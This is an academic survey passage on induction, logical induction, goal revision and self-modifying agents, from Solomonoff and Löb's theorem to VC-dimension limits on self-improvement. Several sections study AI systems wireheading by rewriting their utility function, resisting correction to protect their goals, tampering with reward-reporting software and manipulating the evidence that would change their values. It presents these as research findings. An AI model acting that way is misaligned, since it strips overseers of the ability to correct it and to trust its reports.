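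However, the repair does not work for predictions. To predict the next bit after x, the learner must divide the probability of x followed by 1 by the probability of x. Its estimates of both numbers rise over time, so their ratio may go up or down. Sterkenburg shows that a program cannot even approximate the predictions from below. If it could, another program could write 1s until the predicted probability of a further 1 rose above one half, write a 0, and then start again. The mixture would keep failing on the resulting sequence, which is computable, although it must succeed on every computable sequence.

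The predictions are only limit computable, so a program can't determine how near its current estimate is to the right value. Anyone using the method would have to decide when to stop and make a prediction. If they use a computable rule to decide, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which fails on some computable sequence. If the rule is not computable, nobody can follow it. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal method of prediction can exist.

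### Uncomputability or dependence on a language

Solomonoff's weights also depend on the choice of programming language. In Python, a program that prints 0 forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s forever. In another language, with suitable built-in commands, the second program could be shorter. Two learners using these languages could see the same ten 0s and make opposite predictions.

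Defenders usually reply that enough data will remove the disagreement. A program of fixed length can translate one language into the other, so each learner's probability for any sequence is at least some fixed fraction of the other's. A standard theorem then implies that their predictions converge with probability one. Critics also object that the method is uncomputable, and defenders reply that people can approximate it, for example by limiting the time spent searching for short programs.

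Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the two replies do not work together. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may do this for different sequences, and then the convergence theorem no longer applies. At least one of them will even give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they receive more of the same evidence. Allowing only approximations that give probability zero to the same sequences would rule out some computable patterns before any data arrive. A defender must therefore choose between an uncomputable method with guaranteed convergence and a computable method that may always depend on an arbitrary choice of language.

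Neth shows only that nothing guarantees convergence. Two sensible approximations might still agree on all the data anyone actually collects. Sterkenburg argues, more damagingly, that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's method for some choice of language and time limit. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore excludes no computable predictor, and a designer still has to decide which patterns a learner should favour.

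### Adding a hypothesis later

In Solomonoff's approach, no computable hypothesis is really new. When a learner with limited resources first thinks of one, it can give the hypothesis the weight it would have had at the start and then apply all the old data. For example, a learner might use Laplace's rule for the ten alternating bits above before it thinks of "alternate". The rule gives those ten bits a probability of 1/2772, while "alternate" gives them a probability of 1. Even with an initial weight of 1/1000, "alternate" ends up with a weight of about 0.73.

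Scientists reason in a similar way. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) mentions the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about it long before general relativity explained it, and physicists then counted it as strong evidence for the theory. The danger is that someone can design a hypothesis to fit any data. Solomonoff's weights guard against this, because a hypothesis that merely stores the data needs a long program and so gets a low weight. But no program can calculate the length of the shortest description, so in practice a learner needs some other way to set the initial weight.

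The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a partial rule in 2013. Ordinary updating can remove possibilities, and when it does, the surviving ones keep their relative weights. Karni and Vierø's rule, which they called reverse Bayesianism, requires the same when possibilities are added. If P gives the old probabilities and P⁺ the new ones, then for any two of the old possibilities A and B,

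P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose a driver whose car will not start gives a flat battery a probability of 0.6, an empty tank 0.3 and "something else" 0.1. A friend then mentions immobilisers, anti-theft devices that can stop an engine from starting, which the driver had never heard of. The simplest change is to split the catch-all hypothesis into, say, 0.04 for the immobiliser and 0.06 for anything else. If the driver thinks an immobiliser is more likely than that, he might give it 0.2 and the new catch-all 0.08. That leaves 0.72 for the battery and the tank, which must become 0.48 and 0.24 to keep their two-to-one ratio.

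The rule does not determine how much weight the immobiliser should get or explain where the hypothesis came from, and Fodor would say that the driver could already express that hypothesis. But splitting the catch-all changes what the driver can learn. "Something else" gives no definite probability to a flashing warning light, so he could not properly use the light as evidence until he had a more specific hypothesis.

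### Counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that keeping the old ratios is not always rational. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner, who had said she would be working late, entering his best friend's house. He concludes that she and the friend are having an affair and are not just friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. He now thinks an affair is less likely, relative to friendship, than he did before.

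Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that before the visit he had given an affair a probability of 0.05 and friendship 0.95. He thought a secret visit had a probability of 0.6 in an affair and 0.01 between friends. Multiplying gives 0.03 for an affair and 0.0095 for friendship, or odds of about three to one in favour of an affair. The idea of a party makes the old hypothesis of friendship explain the evidence better, because it raises the probability of a secret visit between friends to, say, 0.05. The product for friendship rises to 0.0475, and the odds are now about three to two against an affair.

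In another of their examples, someone wondering whether a film is a thriller or a comedy realises that the difficulty of its language also matters. She expects the cinema to choose films with simple language, and she associates simple language with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. This time she has drawn a new distinction within the old possibilities rather than thought of another explanation.

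One way to defend the rule is to divide such cases into two steps. The learner first adds the new possibility and keeps the old ratios, then revises its old beliefs in light of what the new possibility brought to mind. This saves the rule, but it leaves the difficult part to the second step, which the rule does not govern. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), Chloé de Canson instead defends ordinary Bayesianism and argues that catch-all hypotheses are less defective than its critics suppose.

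Steele and Stefánsson's examples support their conclusion that there is no general way to minimize changes in belief when awareness grows. A new hypothesis can affect any old belief that depended on its absence, and the old weights do not record which beliefs those are. A program that invents hypotheses would therefore need to keep its reasons as well as its weights, or recalculate its weights from the original data.

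### Prices on sentences

A Bayesian learner also has difficulty with mathematics, even when it can express every relevant sentence. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Since "1 + 1 = 2" implies every mathematical truth, including this one, the learner would have to be as certain of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

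Logical induction, the method that Garrabrant and colleagues proposed, avoids this by treating beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. The method has three parts:

- A deductive process publishes a finite list of theorems each day and never withdraws any.
- The market sets a price for each sentence each day.
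- Traders are programs that decide each day how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. The time they take to decide may grow only as a polynomial in the number of days.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible profits grow without bound. An outcome counts as possible if it is consistent with the theorems published so far. A logical inductor is a market that none of these traders can exploit.

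For example, a trader might notice that a program cannot output both 0 and 1 on the same input. If the market charges 70 cents for "the output is 0" and 50 cents for "the output is 1", the trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20. It will pay out at most a dollar, so it makes at least 20 cents, even if nobody ever runs the program. If the market kept making this mistake on new inputs, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must learn to avoid it.

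Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Each day, their construction combines a growing number of traders into one large trader, then sets prices at which that trader gains almost nothing. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must change gradually as prices change. If a trader buys at one price and sells at a higher one, it does neither at some price in between.

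### How beliefs can run ahead of proofs

If a program can quickly produce a list of provable sentences, one for each day, the price of each day's sentence approaches one dollar over time, even if the deductive process will not produce a proof for millions of years. Otherwise a trader could keep buying the underpriced shares and wait for the proofs. If there is no pattern to find, the inductor learns suitable frequencies instead. For example, if no fast method can predict the digits of π, it will price "the nth digit is a 7" at about ten cents for large n.

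A logical inductor can therefore become confident of theorems before they are proved, but in the limit it gives a price of one dollar only to theorems. If its axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, and Peano arithmetic is consistent, the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" settles strictly between zero and one dollar. Yet as n grows, the inductor becomes nearly certain on day n that no proof of a contradiction has fewer than n symbols. The same holds if the bound on symbols is any computable function of n, however fast it grows.

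A dialectical system would choose arbitrarily between a sentence and its negation, whereas a logical inductor remains uncertain about both. As a result, it may never become certain of a true generalisation, even though it becomes certain of every instance. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method whose beliefs are consistent in the limit can always avoid this.

### Trust in later beliefs

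By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P" only when it can already prove P, so it cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. A logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to sentences, can come closer to this kind of self-trust. Given the supposition that it will assign a sentence a probability above 80% next year, its present probability for that sentence is at least about 80%. This result holds in the long run and uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as strong trust in the system's own reasoning process.

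The gradual threshold matters because of sentences such as "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and its shares are worth a dollar; otherwise they are worthless. When there is one such sentence for each day, the inductor's prices for them approach 50 cents. Whether each sentence is true then depends on tiny differences in price, and traders are not allowed to react to these sharply enough to profit.

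This series is Putnam's sequence in another form. Each sentence has the truth value to which the inductor gave a probability of at most one half, so the inductor loses at least one bit on every sentence. Putnam's argument still applies to logical induction, but logical induction uses a weaker standard under which such failures don't count as irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the inductor's limiting prices do at least as well as Solomonoff and Levin's mixture, up to a constant factor. No program can compute those limiting prices, so this result is consistent with Putnam's argument.

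The inductor's trust extends only to later prices that the same algorithm sets from the same deductive process, not to those of a successor with a different update rule. Learning theory has separate results for such successors. Garrabrant and colleagues also concede that their algorithm is impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, does not select what to reason about, and may approach good prices extremely slowly.

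The method also keeps its language, its axioms and its class of traders fixed. More traders take part each day, as a learner might consider more hypotheses, but they all come from one list that a program can produce in advance. If the language includes a spare symbol T, the inductor will keep some probability on the axioms that make T a truth predicate and some on "T holds of nothing". The deductive process will never prove either, so deduction alone gives the inductor no reason to prefer the truth predicate, which is the more useful concept.

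## Whether a system can revise its own goals for a reason

A program whose goal is to prove more theorems has a reason to prefer a truth predicate to a predicate that holds of nothing. That reason depends on the goal, and it is harder to see what reason a system could have for changing the goal itself.

Suppose a delivery robot starts to protect the paintings it carries. If it does so because undamaged paintings bring in more orders, protecting them is only a means to delivering parcels. If nothing the robot already pursues counts in favour of the change, it had no more reason to protect paintings than to smash them, and the change looks like a fault. So it seems the robot can have a reason for its new goal only if it does not pursue that goal for its own sake. In 1979 the philosopher Bernard Williams defended a principle that supports this dilemma, arguing that people have a reason to do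 something only if sound deliberation from their existing motives could lead them to do it.

### Callard on learning to value something

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) argues that people escape the dilemma whenever they work at acquiring a value. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. She does not love it yet, so love of music cannot be her reason. She may also want a good grade, but if that were her only reason, she would listen only as much as the grade required.

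Callard says that such a student acts on a proleptic reason, one that anticipates a value she does not yet fully grasp. Part of the reason is a motive she already has, which may be admiration for her teacher or a liking for the idea of being cultured. The rest is the value of music as she will understand it later. She treats her present motives as stand-ins and expects to correct them. Callard calls this aspiration, because the student is still learning what she is striving for, and distinguishes it from ambition, in which a person already grasps the goal.

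On Callard's account, the student's reason does not come entirely from her old goals, because she considers them inadequate. The change is not arbitrary either, since she can tell that she hears more in a symphony than she did last month, and her attempt can fail. Callard judges the student's early efforts by the standards of the music lover she later becomes.

One objection is that the student already wanted something more general, such as to appreciate whatever is worth appreciating, so loving music would satisfy an old goal. Callard can answer that such a general wish gives no guidance on how to listen, and that someone who valued music only as one worthwhile thing among others would not yet love it. This answer seems right about the value the student ends up with, but the general wish may still explain why she began.

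A more serious difficulty is that corruption can feel the same as coming to value something good. A recruit to a cult may also admire its members, blame his doubts on his own lack of understanding and find that the doctrine makes more sense each month. If the later self's approval were enough to justify a change of goal, every successful indoctrination would be justified. Callard can say that the music student is responding to something of real value and the recruit is not. But that distinction depends on facts about value that neither of them can yet judge, so it would not help a designer who wanted a program to accept only good changes of goal.

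### Paul on choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a related problem about single decisions. Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned otherwise, such as how a durian tastes, and some change what people care about. Having a first child can do both. Under standard decision theory, a rational person assigns a value to each outcome, weights it by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. Paul argues that would-be parents cannot do this, because they cannot know what being a parent would be like for them. Even if they knew, they would have to decide whether to use their current preferences or the ones they would have as parents.

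Her best-known illustration is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say they love it and would never go back. But the change may have produced their enthusiasm, so it is unclear how much their advice should count while you are still human. Paul suggests choosing instead by whether you want to discover what the new life and its preferences are like. That gives you a reason, but it comes from a value you already place on discovery.

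Elizabeth Harman replied that people can often learn enough from others' testimony about an experience they have not had. Richard Pettigrew proposed treating the value of an unfamiliar outcome as one more uncertainty, with probabilities based on how it has turned out for similar people. Both replies deal with ignorance better than with changing preferences. Pettigrew addressed changing preferences in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), recommending a weighted average of the values a person has at different times. The chooser still has to set the weights, and a person who gives more weight to their future self will sometimes choose differently from one who favours the present.

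Callard objects that Paul compresses a process that usually takes years into one moment. People learn to value parenthood before, during and after the decision to have a child. She also points out that someone who becomes a parent for the sake of discovery is not yet acting on the value that parents see in parenthood.

### Three ways to judge a change of goal

Paul's question about which preferences to use has an exact counterpart in programs that can rewrite their own objectives. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents with a utility function u that scores each step between 0 and 1. The agent discounts later steps, so a score k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as a score now, where γ is below 1. Each action combines something the agent does in the world with its choice of utility function for the next step.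 The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

At time t, let uₜ be the present utility function, uₜ₊₁ the one the agent chooses for the next step, π the present policy and πₜ₊₁ the policy that the chosen utility function will produce. V is the expected discounted value of everything after this step. Three kinds of agent then value an action as follows:

- hedonistic: the expected value of uₜ₊₁ + γV, where V also uses the utility functions the agent will have later
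- ignorant: the expected value of uₜ + γV, where V uses uₜ and assumes that π will choose every later action
- realistic: the expected value of uₜ + γV, where V uses uₜ but assumes that πₜ₊₁ will choose the next action

In Everitt and colleagues' example, a program plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. To see what each agent would do, suppose every step is one game and γ is 0.9. The program wins 60% of its games with its original utility function and 5% with the replacement. Typing the command affects only later games, so the program still has a 60% chance of winning the current one.

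| Agent | Value of leaving the goal alone | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.05 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because a score of 1 at every step gives the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep winning 60% of its games either way, so it is indifferent and may change its goal or damage itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that if it typed the command, it would win the present game with probability 0.6 and later ones with probability 0.05, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.05, so it keeps its goal.

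Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to chooses actions that are just as good by its original utility function. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, but only in ways that don't make its actions worse by that standard.

This is a more precise version of an earlier argument by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro that intelligent systems tend to protect their goals. The protection also applies to goals that their designers got wrong, so a realistic agent will resist correction. It covers only the utility function, so the chess program might leave its goal intact but tamper with the chessboard software that reports its wins.

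Of the three, only the hedonistic agent has a reason to adopt a new final goal. Its reason resembles the kind Callard describes in that the later self sets the standard. But Callard's student can fail to appreciate music, whereas the chess program picks a standard that nothing could fail to meet. So letting the future self judge is not enough to explain why aspiration is reasonable.

### How small errors can corrupt a goal

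The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they always choose the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed this assumption. They considered agents that may choose an action whose value falls short of the best by up to a small amount ε. After t steps of possible self-modification, the most such an agent can lose by its original goal, up to a constant factor, is

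min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.01 at the first step, about 1 at step 45 and the maximum of 10 from step 67 onwards. It grows because the agent discounts the future. Losing everything 66 steps from now reduces the present value by only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or a little under 0.01. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may therefore accept a rewrite that makes it worthless after that time.

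Other imperfections do not grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. Such agents can lose no more with self-modification than without it, because they protect their slightly wrong settings from further change. If the utility function is off by at most ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long the agent runs. In this example, ε is 0.01 and the bound is 0.2.

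These worst cases assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody corrects it. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate so badly. But any real program sometimes chooses badly, so it may well end up with a new final goal. That change would be corruption, because the program would have made it by mistake and would have no reason for its new goal.

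### The Gödel machine

One way to prevent such mistakes is to require a proof before every change. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2005) used this principle to design the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite itself. Its initial software includes axioms that describe its hardware, its utility function, the known features of its environment, the resources that computing uses and the initial software itself. It also includes a first policy, which may be poor, and a program that searches for proofs.

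While the first policy runs, the searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now would yield more expected utility than continuing to search. If it finds both, the machine switches. Continuing to search could turn up other rewrites later, so the proof also shows that waiting for a better one is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to Gödel's limits on what can be proved.

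A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its software, including its proof searcher and its utility function. But it must first prove that the rewrite would increase utility, which its axioms define by its current utility function. It can therefore adopt a new utility function only if it proves that doing so would bring about more of what the current one rewards. It evaluates a change of goal as a realistic agent does, except that it uses proof instead of calculation.

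Bill Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that proofs about the outside world do not give complete certainty. A machine can prove that a rewrite has a higher expected utility only by assuming probabilities for how its environment behaves. If those probabilities are wrong, the rewrite may be harmful even if the proof is valid.

Schmidhuber thought the limits on proof should not cause concern, since people cannot do much either when a change cannot be proved useful. Yet people often adopt new methods on good evidence without proof, and Turing argued on these grounds for letting machines make mistakes. The later Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on evidence, testing its rewrites rather than proving them useful.

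### Löb's theorem and the obstacle to self-trust

Requiring proofs causes a further problem when the new program will itself act on proofs. It comes from Löb's theorem, that a formal system T with enough arithmetic proves "if T proves P, then P" only when it already proves P. Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955, and it follows from Gödel's second theorem in three steps:

1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Then T together with not-P proves that T does not prove P.
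2. If T does not prove P, then T together with not-P is consistent, because a contradiction derived from not-P would amount to a proof of P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T together with not-P proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, T together with not-P is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

Now suppose an agent A takes an action only if the system T proves that the action will achieve a goal G. A is considering whether to build a successor B, which follows the same rule and also uses T.

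1. A can prove that B will take an action b only if T proves "if B does b, then G".
2. To conclude that B will achieve G, A needs the further statement that if T proves "if B does b, then G", then B's doing b really does lead to G.
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves this further statement only if it already proves "if B does b, then G".

So A would have to check each of B's possible actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor to handle situations A has not thought about. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced their paper, they studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. The obstacle can stop a system from approving even a successor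 that shares its goal.

The same theorem affects ordinary logics of knowledge, which say that whatever an agent knows is true. If an agent can know this principle about itself and can form sentences that refer to its own knowledge, Löb's argument lets it derive every sentence, including contradictions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds such inconsistencies in several logics of knowledge and belief that game theorists and computer scientists use, and proposes two replacements.

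### Attempts to get round the obstacle

A can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But if A uses the third theory in a progression like Turing's, with reflection axioms added at each stage, its successor must use the second, and after a few generations the progression has no weaker theory left to use.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper describes a way to avoid this descent, using a theory with a symbol κ for an unspecified number. If κ is above zero and the theory proves a sentence about κ, it may infer the same sentence about κ − 1. Suppose that each agent must prove that its action will avoid disaster for the next κ steps. A knows that B will have proved this for the κ steps after B takes over, so A can infer that B will avoid disaster for κ − 1 steps. Adding the step before B takes over gives the κ steps that A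 had to prove. Each agent can approve the next in this way without the theory becoming weaker.

This works for a goal of avoiding something at every step. Goals of doing something eventually are harder. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show why in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, using an example they call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some time, and it doesn't matter when. If it fully trusts its later self, it can reason that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or make sure that someone does, so it has no need to press it today. The same reasoning applies every day, so the agent never presses the button. The agent therefore needs enough trust in its later self to allow obviously safe rewrites, but not so much that it puts off its goal forever.

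The mathematician Nik Weaver distinguishes proving a sentence from being entitled to assert it. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a machine can reason from "my successor has proved this" to "this is assertible", which Löb's theorem does not forbid. But if the successor has proved only that the goal is assertible, the first machine concludes that it is assertible that the goal is assertible. Each time a machine relies on a successor's proof, it adds another "it is assertible that", and it cannot in general remove these to conclude that the goal will be achieved.

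Another approach is to give up proof and use probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. This makes possible, for example, logical induction's trust in its later prices. The paper also sketches results for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the outset. If the world responds only to what an agent does, a policy that includes self-modification cannot do better than one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

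Demski and colleagues do not find this satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self. A second version chooses one action at a time and so faces later choices, but it can coordinate badly with itself. For example, someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again. The agent earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red. Their theorem for this version has to assume that such failures don't happen, which comes close to assuming that the agent can trust itself. *Vingean Reflection*, a set of notes from an earlier workshop, had called the solutions of the time "by no means satisfactory", even though those solutions dealt with both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination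 paradox.

### When the old goal no longer refers to anything

A system can lose its goal without trying to change it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent with a goal about the movement of atoms, such as keeping part of a room at a certain temperature. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum mechanics, its new model of the world may not mention atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent's ontology, its model of what exists, has changed. A change throughout a mind, which Benson-Tilsen calls diasystemic, could make a system lose many goals at once in this way.

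A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, since those stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent whose goal is defined only by a signal may manipulate that signal.

De Blanc's own method translates the goal from the agent's old model to its new one. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. For each state, a model gives the probability of each observation and, for each action, the probability of each next state. The agent looks for a map φ that assigns every new state a probability distribution over old states, and a second map in the opposite direction. Translating a new state into old terms, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting directly with the new model, and the same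 should hold in the other direction. The two models should also predict similar observations for corresponding states. De Blanc measures the mismatches with Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and chooses the pair of maps that minimises their sum. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ assigns to them.

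He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that there are four positions, can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five positions. After ten runs of a simple search, the best map matched the new positions to the old ones like this:

| New position | Corresponding old position |
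|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new right end gets a value of 1 and every other position gets 0, as expected. The result is less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand in the second position. The same map then gives the new second position a value of 1 and the new third position, which the old model did not distinguish, a value of about 0.5.

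The map depends only on how states behave, so it can sometimes preserve a goal based on a false theory. Chemists once thought that metals lose a substance called phlogiston when they burn or rust. An agent that wanted to keep the phlogiston in a piece of iron could translate that goal into keeping the iron from combining with oxygen. But de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

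Some translations also leave a choice that the old goal does not settle. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that Newton's term "mass" corresponds equally well to two quantities in relativity, one that increases with speed and one that does not. An agent that wanted to keep a spacecraft's mass constant would have to pick one. At ordinary speeds the two quantities are nearly equal, so the agent's past behaviour fits both, but near the speed of light they would require different actions. Either choice would add content to the agent's goal, and the old goal gives it no reason to prefer one over the other.

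### New final goals with a reason behind them

Under the assumptions made about them, realistic agents, Gödel machines and tiling agents preserve their final goals, and de Blanc's agent translates its goal. Ignorant and error-prone agents may corrupt their goals. But the theorem about realistic agents depends on Everitt and colleagues' assumption that the world never responds to an agent's self-modifications, only to its other actions. Demski and colleagues need a similar assumption.

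Suppose that a collector can read the delivery robot's code and will send it thousands of parcels if the robot values paintings for their own sake. A realistic robot would judge the possible futures by its present goal and might well make the change. It would then protect paintings even if the collector stopped sending parcels and protecting them slowed its deliveries. The dilemma therefore fails, because it assumed that a goal adopted for the sake of an old goal must remain a means to it. However, the robot adopts the new goal because having it will bring more deliveries, not because paintings are worth protecting. Callard's student was looking for a reason based on the worth of the thing valued.

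Programs that learn their goals from evidence come closer to revising them for a reason. A delivery robot might start with equal weight on two goals, delivering quickly and delivering gently, and treat customers' complaints as evidence about which it should pursue. If complaints lead it to favour gentle delivery, it has a reason that concerns what it should be doing. But it can only shift weight among goals its designer listed, using a rule its designer chose for weighing evidence. Its overall objective, to satisfy whichever listed goal the evidence supports, has not changed.

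If the designer instead lets the evidence overwrite the robot's utility function, a realistic robot will want to turn off the learning while its present function is in force. It also has an incentive to influence the evidence. If it finds quick deliveries easier to achieve than gentle ones, it might ask only impatient customers. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out when agents that learn their values have such an incentive, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. This agent receives compensation for any expected loss from a change of values. If it expects a total utility of 6 under its present goal and 2 under the new one, it receives an extra 4 when the change happens, so it gains nothing by encouraging or resisting the change. An indifferent agent can acquire an entirely new final goal, but only whoever makes the change has a reason for it.

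Callard's student differs from all these agents because she regards her present idea of what is valuable as a poor attempt at something she can't yet state. A program could represent part of this by giving some weight to "a goal not on my list", as the driver in the earlier example did with "something else". But without some information about that goal, the program could not evaluate whether its actions brought the goal closer.

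## What learning theory guarantees when a system changes itself

A program can change how it learns without changing its goal. The weather program would do this if it switched from fitting straight lines to fitting curves, but it would then need more data to choose well among its hypotheses. Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, gives a formula for how much more data it would need.

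### Capacity and the number of examples

Suppose the weather program now predicts whether it will rain tomorrow. It calculates a polynomial in today's temperature and predicts rain whenever the result is positive. Its true error is the proportion of all days, past and future, that it gets wrong, but the program can measure its error only on the days in its records.

The usual measure of a hypothesis class's capacity is its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of points on which the hypotheses can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. With straight lines, the weather program can produce all four patterns for two temperatures. It cannot produce "rain, dry, rain" for three temperatures in increasing order, because a straight line crosses zero only once, so the VC dimension of this class is 2. For polynomials of degree up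 to k, it is k + 1.

Let K be the VC dimension of a class and n the number of examples, drawn independently from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class satisfies

|true error − error on the examples| ≤ c √((K + log(1/δ)) / n)

where c is a constant that is the same for all classes and distributions. Taking c as 1 for illustration, and asking for a gap of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, gives these numbers:

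| VC dimension | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 5,200 |
| 100 | 41,200 |
| 1,000 | 401,200 |

For large classes of hypotheses, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the class's capacity. If every hypothesis's error on the examples is within 0.05 of its true error, the hypothesis with the lowest error on the examples has a true error within 0.10 of the best in the class. This is because the examples can understate the chosen hypothesis's error by at most 0.05 and overstate the best one's by at most 0.05.

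A class of hypotheses is distribution-free learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough whatever the distribution. No class with infinite VC dimension has this property. For any number m, such a class can produce every pattern of labels on some set of 2m points. If those points are labelled by coin toss and m examples are drawn from them at random, at least half the points will be missing from the examples, and any method will label those correctly only half the time on average. Its average error is therefore at least a quarter, even though some hypothesis in the class makes no errors.

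### When edits enlarge the set of models

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, applied this theory to agents that rewrite themselves. They divide an agent into five parts that it can edit:

- its learning algorithm, such as the size of its steps and when it stops
- its representation, meaning the hypothesis class
- its architecture, such as the wiring of a neural network
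- its substrate, the kind of computer and memory it runs on
- its metacognitive rule, which selects the edits to consider and approve

The agent edits itself only if it can prove that the edit immediately increases its utility. This rule is more short-sighted than the Gödel machine's, which also requires a proof that switching is better than searching further. The utility function can be almost any computable function that never decreases when the agent fits its current data better.

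The reachable set contains every model the agent could arrive at through some sequence of approved edits. Wang and colleagues prove that distribution-free learning remains possible under self-modification if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension. If the dimension is finite, the ordinary bound for a single fixed class applies to the whole set, however many edits the agent makes. If it is infinite, the argument with coin tosses applies to the set.

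In the paper's first version, from October 2025, the theorem required only a common limit on the VC dimension of each class the agent might adopt. The version that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026 instead limits the VC dimension of all the reachable models taken together. An agent can meet the first condition and still learn nothing about new cases. For example, it could build a model that memorises its data and answers "no" to everything else, then make this model the only member of its new class. A class with one member has VC dimension 0, so every class the agent adopts has the lowest possible capacity. But the reachable models include a memorising model for every possible set of data.

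The theorem supports the view that a self-modifying program should be judged by its whole code. For this guarantee, an agent that changes its hypothesis class many times is equivalent to one that started with every hypothesis it could reach. The agent can still go beyond its initial class, as the weather program does when it adopts curves. But a designer who wants a guarantee that covers everything the agent might adopt has to limit the reachable hypotheses in advance.

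Edits to the other parts matter mostly because they can change the reachable set. A new architecture counts as a new hypothesis class. A better learning algorithm cannot make up for infinite capacity. Moving to another general-purpose computer does not change the number of examples needed, but moving to a machine with fixed memory can make learning impossible even when capacity is low. For example, the rules "answer yes for every number from k upwards", one for each whole number k, have a VC dimension of only 1. But a learner with N memory states can output at most N different rules, so it will fail on most values of k.

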